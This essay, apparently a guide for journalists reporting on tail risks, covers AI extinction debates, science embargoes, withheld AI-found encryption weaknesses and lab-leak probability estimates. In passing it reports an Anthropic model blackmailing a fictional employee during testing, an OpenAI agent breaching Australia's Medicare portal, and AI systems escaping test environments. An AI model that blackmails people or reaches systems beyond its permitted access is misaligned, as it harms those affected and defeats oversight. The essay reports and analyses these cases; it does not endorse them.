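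A defender of the film could reply that balance is false only when evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one side, and Weiss-Blatt does not show this. She cites no survey of researchers, and the median answer in the best-known one was 5 percent for extinction or a similar loss of control, which is too high to count as dismissing the risk. Li's achievements in computer vision do not make her an authority on whether a future system would escape human control. Yudkowsky has worked on that question for many years and co-founded a research institute devoted to it, which the remark about fan fiction leaves out. His views on airstrikes are relevant to whether people should follow his advice, but not to whether his prediction is correct.

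This reply works if the question is whether AI poses a serious risk of extinction, but not if it is whether superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes. A median of 5 percent is far from near-certainty, so a film that presented his view as one of two equal camps would mislead its audience. To settle the dispute, someone would have to write down the question the film asks its experts, find out how researchers answer it, and time how long the film gives each position. Weiss-Blatt did not do this. She also accuses the film both of treating unequal views as equal and of giving the pessimists "disproportionate authority", which are different faults.

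She is on firmer ground with the film's factual claims, which a reporter can check without deciding who is right about extinction.

- **Blackmail.** Roher asks whether anybody taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and an interviewee says it learned to do so on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Both can be true, but viewers needed to hear about the prompts.
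- **Sandwiches.** Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI, says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists many laws that already cover AI, including consumer protection and privacy law. Her list shows that AI is not lawless, but most of it concerns how companies use or sell a product, and Leahy was talking about development.
- **Water.** The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt points out that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. She adds that data centres in one dry Arizona county used 905 million gallons in a year, while its golf courses used 29 billion.

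The water claim is about a present harm, so the film's loose checking also helped people other than those who predict extinction. Several reviewers quoted by Techdirt wanted tougher questions for everyone, and one complained that pessimists and enthusiasts alike got "little pushback". That criticism is better supported than the charge of false balance. Weiss-Blatt writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, so she has a position of her own, but anyone can check her corrections.

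She also raises a disclosure problem. By her account, the film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the two camps and ends with his call to action. His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for messaging among people worried about extinction. The funding does not show that Harris is wrong, but it makes him a poor choice for a neutral guide.

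### Five experts, and quotes on request

In October 2025 The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, asked five of them whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*).

The score is almost worthless as a measure of expert opinion. Even if 70 percent of all experts thought the answer was yes, five chosen at random would mostly say no about one time in six, and an editor doesn't choose at random. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how much people disagree, since someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent might give either answer.

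The format has advantages over a pair of opposing quotes. Each person has room to explain, so readers can compare their reasons, and the article discloses that Aaron Snoswell had worked on a project funded by OpenAI. The article would have lost little if its introduction had left out the score and described what the five disagreed about.

Science media centres make experts even easier to find. When a story breaks, they collect comments from researchers and send them to newsrooms for free. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3 percent chance of hitting Earth, the Australian Science Media Centre supplied comments from seven researchers and listed each one's conflicts of interest (Scimex, *Global defence plan triggered as asteroid has small chance of hitting Earth*, 2025). One researcher, the bioethicist Evie Kendal, disclosed travel funding from a US Air Force research office.

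Most of the comments were calm and accurate, and would have been good material for a reporter on a deadline. Several said that the asteroid would probably miss, and one gave the 98.7 percent chance of a miss alongside the chance of a hit. Hadrien Devillepoix, who runs a network of cameras that track fireballs, added that the asteroid would soon be too faint to see and that astronomers might not know until 2028 whether it would hit.

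But none of the seven belonged to the three groups that were calculating the odds, and none warned that the odds might well rise before they fell. One said they would normally go down, though the specialists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had been expecting a rise for more than two weeks. The seven could explain what an asteroid might do to a city, or who should decide whether to deflect it, but reporters needed to ask someone who worked on the calculation how the odds were likely to change.

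The choice of quote could also change a story's tone without changing the facts. The astrophysicist Tamara Davis told Scimex that the asteroid was "too small to cause a major threat", while Fred Jourdan, another of the seven, spoke of potentially devastating local consequences. Both were describing damage to one area. If ten newspapers use the same comment, readers may also mistake one person's opinion, sent out by one office, for wide agreement.

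### Matching the person to the claim

A prediction that AI will kill everyone within ten years combines several claims, and no single person is an authority on all of them.

| Part of the claim | Whom to ask |
|---|---|
| AI systems have already broken out of test environments | The staff who ran the tests, and outside security researchers who have seen the records |
| Developers cannot reliably control their systems | Researchers who test those systems, including some the developers do not pay |
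| AI will soon improve itself with little human help | AI researchers and forecasters, with their past predictions |
| Governments and companies will not stop in time | People who study regulation, arms control and the industry |
| The benefits are worth the risk | The public and its representatives, since no technical training settles this |

An Anthropic researcher may know more than almost anyone about the tests but no more than a well-read voter about what Congress will do. A famous sceptic's knowledge may be just as uneven. A reporter can quote both by asking each about what they know and telling readers when a source goes beyond it.

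These questions are worth asking before a name goes into a story:

- Which part of the claim has this person studied, and who has studied the rest?
- Can someone with no stake repeat the calculation or inspect the evidence?
- Would this person probably have said the same thing if the danger were much larger, or much smaller?
- Would specialists in a neighbouring field give a different answer, and has anyone asked them?
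- If the story says "most experts", who counted them, and what exactly was the question?
- If the person holds a minority view, does the story say so next to the quote and explain the reasons for it?

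## Embargoes, advance review and withheld details

Even the right expert can't assess evidence that nobody will show them. In science news, a journal often decides who sees it and when.

### How a journal embargo works

After accepting a paper, a journal sets a publication date. Several days before, its press office gives the paper and a summary to reporters who have agreed to hold their stories until then. The reporters interview the researchers and show the paper to other scientists, who also keep it to themselves. When the embargo ends, all outlets can publish. A reporter who publishes early may lose early access to future papers.

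Embargoes give reporters time to check a study. Without one, an outlet that rushed out a story would beat a rival that spent two days phoning statisticians. Britain's Science Media Centre also often learns of studies early, so that it can have experts' reactions ready.

Vincent Kiernan, a journalist turned academic, argued in his 2006 book *Embargoed Science* that journals should give up embargoes. In his view, they lead reporters to cover the same few papers at the same time and to neglect how scientists work and who pays them. Ivan Oransky's blog Embargo Watch has the narrower aim of recording how journals and press offices misuse embargoes, for example by placing them on papers that anyone can already read online.

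Kiernan's complaint applies to tail risks, because a journal's publication schedule would never have prompted a story about Brookhaven's quiet correction of its collider safety report. But ending embargoes would not give reporters more time to talk to experts on the day a paper appears.

### The maize study that reporters could not show to experts

On 19 September 2012 a team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini, of the University of Caen in France, published a study reporting tumours, organ damage and early deaths in rats that had eaten genetically modified maize for two years. According to Scientific American's *Hyped Genetically Modified Maize Study Faces Growing Scrutiny*, only selected journalists saw the paper in advance, and each had to sign an agreement not to discuss it with other scientists before the embargo ended. The publicity campaign also included a book and a film about the work.

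The agreement kept the delay but removed its main benefit, because the Science Media Centre could not collect reactions as usual. The reporters who knew about the study could not give the centre a copy or tell it what the paper contained.

An outside statistician could quickly have spotted that the groups were too small for a strain of rat prone to tumours. The team had used 200 rats in groups of ten. For each sex there was one control group and nine groups that received the maize, the weedkiller Roundup or both. If, as a round figure, half of such rats develop tumours within two years whatever they eat, the chance that at least seven in a group of ten do so is about 17 percent. Across nine groups, the chance that at least one reaches seven is about 82 percent. A reporter who heard only about the worst group could therefore write a frightening story even if the maize were harmless.

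Séralini agreed that more rats would have made the study statistically stronger. He said he had not designed it to show differences in tumour rates, because he had not expected any. That is a fair explanation of the design, but also a good reason not to make tumours the headline result.

CRIIGEN, a French non-profit whose scientific council Séralini led, set the terms, according to Times Higher Education's *Shock troops check 'poor' GM study*. Its spokesman replied that "an embargo is needed for any research published". He was defending the delay, but the critics objected to the ban on consulting experts. Embargo Watch called the arrangement an "outrageous abuse of the embargo system", as quoted in Vice's *A great study on science mixing terribly with PR machines*.

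Columbia Journalism Review credits Oransky with exposing the agreement, which he learned of from early reports by AFP, Reuters and the BBC. By mentioning it, those outlets had at least given readers a reason for caution. Reporters could have refused to sign and published a day later with outside comment. Vice thought the story had seemed too big to wait, since California was then debating whether to label genetically modified food.

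The French prime minister and the European Commission announced official reviews of the paper on 20 September, one day after it was published, according to The Scientist's *Anti-GM Crop Study Gets Audited*. The journal later retracted it. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014) replied that their first critics were mostly plant biologists with no experience in toxicology, and that they themselves had answered every criticism. Under an ordinary embargo, reporters could have asked a toxicologist about the study before publication.

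### Three reasons to make the public wait

Institutions hold back information for different reasons, though people often call any delay an "embargo". The reason determines who should see the evidence in the meantime.

| Reason for the wait | Who needs to see the evidence meanwhile | When the wait should end |
|---|---|---|
| To let others check the result | Specialists who are free to disagree in public | When they finish, or at a fixed deadline |
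| To coordinate publicity | Nobody in particular; the publisher chooses | At the announced hour |
| To keep dangerous details from people who might misuse them | People who can judge the danger or reduce it | When the danger has passed, or secrecy no longer helps |

After the scare over asteroid 1997 XF11, astronomers adopted a 72-hour review so that specialists could check predictions. The groups tracking 2024 YR4 also compared their results before its chance of impact passed 1 percent. CERN, scientists in Alameda and the organisers of the 2023 statement on AI extinction were coordinating publicity. CERN invited the press to watch the Large Hadron Collider start up, the Alameda scientists gave one newspaper exclusive access to their sea-salt test, and the organisers collected signatures before releasing the statement. The US biosecurity board wanted details removed from the bird flu papers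 because it thought publishing them would be dangerous. China has also withheld data on the origin of COVID-19, though it is hard to see how sharing them would be dangerous.

An institution may have more than one reason for restricting information and mention only the most respectable. The Sustainable Food Trust, a British charity, defended the terms of the maize embargo by citing the sensitivity of the results and the risk of a leak. A reporter can test such an explanation by asking who has seen the evidence and whether they are free to criticise it.

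### AI results without a journal

AI researchers often post papers online before any journal has reviewed them, and companies announce results on their own websites. A company can brief chosen reporters early on whatever terms it likes. Readers learn those terms only if reporters publish them, as AFP, Reuters and the BBC did with the maize agreement.

How easily outsiders can check an AI company's result depends on what the company publishes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold the details.

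In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained why outsiders could check one result more easily than the other. The HAWK attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send anyone the code to test whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed. For such results, a computer can check a formal proof, but experts often still have to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

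That November, Anthropic gave outsiders time to examine a more alarming result about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On 16 November the company sent its findings to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of academic and industry cryptographers. Anthropic published its papers on 30 November, and the panel released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day.

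The panel explained that Anthropic had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the standards. If engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Against the current standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than the best known attacks need. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, could therefore report both the discovery and its limits the next day. Anthropic also published computer-checkable versions of its proofs.

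This was a good use of a delay, but rumours spread during those two weeks, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA, one of the main methods of protecting internet traffic. A longer review gives more people a chance to hint at what they have seen.

Readers also needed to know who the reviewers were. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that the panel listed 21 members and that Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, had announced it. Weis said the panel was independent of the company. The panel had not explained how it would choose cases or publish its findings, so the best evidence of its independence was its assessment, which other cryptographers could compare with the papers.

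### A weakness without a name

On 2 December, two days after those papers came out, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods.

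The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA also called the discoveries "a significant threat", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages. They are compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread. But a reader who saw only one would have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which it was.

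In *Feds*, a report for the news site The Record, Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's published work. They also noted that the NSA had told operators to remove several common encryption methods but had not said that anyone had broken them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre answered one of those questions on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms "currently in use" and was "not in the same ballpark" as the published research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals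 to be able to exploit the discovery.

His remarks made the story much clearer, and they came from a named official. But his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so Britain had not found the weakness independently. Martin did not report whether British cryptographers had checked the mathematics.

On 5 December the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The weaknesses did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards or immediately threaten the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and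 the exact dates of the discoveries.

### What the newspapers added

The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, a version of RSA used in online finance. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The report was useful because it contradicted a specific and frightening rumour, although readers could not check the sources' claim.

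*The New York Times*, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request. In the joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, so they were opposing restrictions as well as informing the public.

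VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, added that Google had made similar but lesser progress. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He wrote that the government had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. He concluded that this looked like "smart, proactive thinking", which readers could not check. He did not mention that OpenAI has funded local newsrooms at Axios, the company he runs.

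On 4 December, Soghoian (2026) collected other clues from specialists in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The programmer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, another way of protecting internet traffic. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

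Valsorda's inference was the easiest to evaluate because anyone could read the same list. But the NSA might have included a method for other reasons, and it had not approved any of those methods for national security systems.

Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry it out. Suppose an attack should take 2¹²⁸ steps and someone finds one that takes 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 268 million times faster. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the new attack took only 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in about 20 minutes. A reporter could write "researchers have broken encryption" about either result.

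By the evening of 5 December, a reporter could establish from named sources that the weaknesses existed, affected cryptography in use and were separate from the published papers. Nobody without access to the withheld details could tell how serious the weaknesses were. An accurate summary would have been: "Two AI companies have found weaknesses in encryption that people use today. They and two governments see no immediate danger, but they have not released the evidence that would let others check."

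The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, managed something similar with even less information. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) called the news "a big deal, but not the end of the world" and advised people to keep their software updated.

### The cost of withholding

The companies had a strong reason to withhold their methods, because a working attack could expose private data before anyone had replaced the weak algorithms. Even naming an algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But organisations that do not know which systems are affected cannot easily decide what to replace first.

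Derek Johnson wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) that people online had responded to the lack of details with increasingly dire speculation. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, at one point fell about 15 percent in a day, although nobody had published evidence that the findings endangered it. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, made matters worse by replying "there are things worse than that" when asked on X whether someone had broken RSA-2048. He then deleted the post.

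By the weekend an unnamed US official was assuring Axios that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Whitehouse had already given a better reassurance under his own name, because he described who might be able to exploit the weakness, which gave the public some idea of how serious it was without helping an attacker.

Officials could also have asked named outside cryptographers to read the findings in confidence and publish a judgment of how serious the findings were. The review panel had just done this for the lattice papers. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew about the newer findings were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. Journals also threaten to cut off reporters who break an embargo, but only until the embargo ends, whereas the companies gave no date for releasing the details.

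The wait could be long. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its sealed paper now. Readers could later use it to confirm that nobody had altered the paper's record of what the company knew, though not that the result was correct.

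The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may benefit when a weakness stays secret, which is another reason to ask for an end date. Soghoian pointed out that nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did. He thought the American government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws probably did not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

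### The Medicare breach

Keeping details from the public can be sensible while someone repairs a system, but the people responsible for the system need to know at once. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

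Both judgments can be right, because a breach may do little damage and its owner may still need to check what the intruder saw and whether others could use the same route. None of the three reasons for a delay would justify keeping this from the government for months. Officials could have helped check what had happened, and telling them privately need not have revealed the weakness to anyone else.

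A reporter should also find out when OpenAI's staff first knew of the breach. If they discovered it in June, the company was slow to disclose it. If they discovered it only in September, the company had failed to notice what its own agent was doing, which is arguably more worrying. The date of the public announcement doesn't show which happened, so a story about any such incident should give the dates of the event, its discovery and the first notice to the victim.

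### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

Outsiders working inside a company might learn of such problems sooner. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

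OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. It described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These rights are an improvement on relying on a company's own account of its tests, because an evaluator who sees the records can contradict the company in public. The company's lack of a veto matters most when the findings are embarrassing. The reporters with early access to the maize study could not arrange for any outside scientist to contradict it on publication day.

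The checking is still limited to what evaluators can see and print. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but a government gives bank examiners their powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR in. An agreed scope can also leave out the most important question. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public from a dangerous method or the company from criticism. The December cryptography findings would probably have qualified for redaction under either arrangement, so the public would not necessarily have learned much more through the right to publish.

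METR also works at both companies. Its reports on each could be excellent, but any agreement between them would still reflect only one organisation's judgment. Reporters could ask another evaluator whether it had seen the same records and reached the same conclusion.

Without revealing anything dangerous, evaluators can state what they asked to see, what the company refused, how many passages it removed and why, and how long it asked them to wait before publishing. If a report leaves this out, a reporter can ask the evaluator and print the answers alongside the findings.

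## What a reported probability rests on, and how readers take it

Reporters covering a tail risk usually want a figure for the chance of disaster. Scientists may calculate it from telescope measurements or accident records, or they may give an opinion, but the percentage looks the same in a headline either way.

| Risk | Where the figure comes from | What new data could settle, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
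| Asteroid impact | Measured positions and the law of gravity | Whether the asteroid will hit, often within days or weeks, but after years if it fades from view first |
| Collider disaster | Theory, and the survival of stars that cosmic rays have struck for billions of years | Better theory or more stars could lower the upper limit over several years; nobody can measure the probability itself |
| Pandemic from a laboratory | Records of laboratory infections and models of how diseases spread | Fuller records could narrow the infection rate within a few years; nobody can ethically test whether an altered virus spreads among people |
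| Harm from solar geoengineering | Climate models and the effects of past eruptions | Small outdoor tests could show within a few years how particles behave; effects on regional rainfall might take decades of full-scale use to detect |
| AI catastrophe | Expert judgement, tests of current systems and past incidents | Tests can show within weeks what a current system does; whether people could control a far more capable one may stay open until someone builds it |

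Climate models are less reliable than the law of gravity. Ord and colleagues point out that a model may predict global temperature adequately but not local rainfall. The harms people fear from solar geoengineering are mostly local, so the models are weakest at predicting what readers most want to know. A single probability also can't describe the danger, because the danger depends on how much sunlight governments decide to reflect and for how long.

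An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment shows that its developer's containment failed. Estimating the probability of extinction from that breakout also requires an argument about what more capable systems will do.

Ord and colleagues suggest partly checking forecasts of unprecedented disasters by seeing whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common ones. AI forecasters have begun to make such predictions. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the median estimate was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031. Forecasters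 who do well on many questions like this will deserve more trust, although skill at predicting cyberattacks may not carry over to predicting extinction.

### Two estimates from one accident record

In December 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated how likely research on viruses like Ron Fouchier's was to start a pandemic. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) began with American records from laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. Four workers had caught infections there in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Models of flu gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off global spread. Multiplying these figures gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance that a laboratory would cause a pandemic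 in a given year.

They then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and they assumed the virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of the people it infected. Their published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the lower figure looks like a mistake. If 24 percent of seven billion people catch a virus that kills 1 percent of them, nearly 17 million die, and a reporter could have found this discrepancy with a calculator. Their next result, a minimum of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, also requires a figure close to 20 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, later repeated the 2 million figure in a quotation from another author.

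Fouchier answered in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Starting from the same American record, he concluded that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), published alongside it, disputed nearly every step.

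| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections was viral, and he counts workers instead of laboratories | 14 | Seeing no cases does not mean there is no risk, and many people with access seldom work in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many workers in the accident record had already had vaccines |
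| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 | The record already reflects prompt treatment too, and someone has to notice the accident |
| An infected worker gives off less virus | 100 | Between 5 and 8 is more realistic, and only with early detection |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

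Together, these adjustments make Fouchier's estimate about 40 million times lower than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Without the assumed factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

The American record contained no viral infections, as Fouchier said, but seven years of records cannot show that such infections are extremely rare. When an event has not been seen in a given number of trials, statisticians commonly take three divided by that number as a cautious upper limit on its probability. Three divided by 2,044 is about 0.15 percent, not much lower than the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

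His multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless or did not know that it contained bird flu. The first laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine rules could not protect people in the laboratory that received the material. As an invented example, suppose that a mix-up like this infects someone once in a million years, and that the infection has a 5 percent chance of spreading. That would cause an outbreak once in 20 million years, more than a thousand times as often as Fouchier calculated.

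A newer model, from *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), gives a rough check on his two factors of 100. It simulated what would happen after one laboratory worker caught a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, at least 50 people became infected in 42 percent of the simulations. Testing staff five times a week and isolating those who tested positive lowered this to between 12 and 19 percent. The virus was different, and quarantine after a known accident should work better than routine testing, but a reduction of about two-thirds is much smaller than a hundredfold reduction.

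Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is therefore closer to what the record can support, although its worst case again assumes a virus that has the death rate of wild bird flu and spreads easily among people. Fouchier called his own figures "conservative", while Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons theirs might be too high, such as the extra precautions in laboratories like Fouchier's.

Later estimates are easy to misread because they use different units. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that put the chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. The top of that range matches Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it covers all such research in the United States, while theirs covers one laboratory. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2.5 percent over five years for 14 laboratories combined. A reported "one-in-a-thousand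 chance of a lab-made pandemic" means little unless the reporter says how many laboratories and years it covers.

Better data could narrow the range. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* notes that records of what laboratories do and how often their precautions fail are incomplete. Many laboratories do not routinely test workers' blood for unnoticed infections. Governments could require both the records and the tests, and would have useful data within a few years.

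### The chance that the argument is wrong

A figure like once in 33 billion years is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Ord and colleagues express this with a short formula, in which X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe, and P(X|A) is its probability if the argument is sound.

The argument must be either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in only two ways:

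P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. P(X and A) is therefore P(X|A) × P(A), and the same rule applies to the other term:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A scientist's published estimate is P(X|A), the probability of an event X if the scientist's argument A is sound. Readers want P(X), the overall probability, which also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely X would be in that case. In Fouchier's estimate, for example, X is an outbreak from his laboratory in a given year.

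- P(X|A) is 3 in 100 billion, his upper figure.
- P(not A) is 1 percent, a number invented for this example, so P(A) is 99 percent.
- P(X|not A) is 0.1 percent, borrowed from the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range as an illustration.

The first half of the formula comes to about 3 in 100 billion, and the second half is 0.1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000 a year, more than 300,000 times Fouchier's figure, even though the reader was 99 percent sure that Fouchier was right.

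The obvious objection is that anyone can get any answer by making up the last two numbers. If P(X|not A) is one in a billion instead of 0.1 percent, the total is 4 in 100 billion, and Fouchier's estimate barely changes. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to give P(X|not A).

There is better evidence for P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained mistakes. Experts have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million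 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

But most scientific errors are harmless, so evidence that scientists make mistakes does not show that those mistakes hide catastrophes. Lipsitch and Inglesby's apparent slip over the death toll, for example, does not affect their estimate of how likely a pandemic is. The formula is a good reason to distrust an extremely small figure, but it can't be used to calculate the correct one. A reporter can ask whether anyone has reached the same conclusion through an independent argument, since two such arguments are less likely to both be wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team try to show that the experiment is dangerous while another makes an objective assessment.

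The formula matters much less when the estimate is large. If an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, the same two guesses of 1 percent and 0.1 percent lower it only to 9.9 percent. When a prediction is close to certain catastrophe, the correction usually lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 99 percent chance of catastrophe if it is sound, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is flawed, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 81 percent.

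### The questions behind the AI figures

The AI survey that reporters cite most often is Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering most of them $50 to take part. The emails went to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded. Each respondent received only some of the questions, including one of three about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also estimated the chance that AI able to do every task better than people would have an extremely bad effect in the long run.

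| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI that outperforms people at every task has an extremely bad effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

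Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers on average. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and the gap between the two means is larger than chance would usually produce. The narrower question's wording probably made the danger easier to imagine.

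All four of the survey's questions produced similar medians, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the organisation that ran it, argues that this makes the result robust. But all four asked for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold in another format. Grace and colleagues mention a related study by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates gave estimates of the danger from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might be less sensitive to the format because they have more practice with numbers.

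The low response rate is normal for such a large survey, and the invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting people with strong views. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found nothing that would change the results much. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many people refused for his reason, the survey overstates concern, but we can't tell from one refusal how many did.

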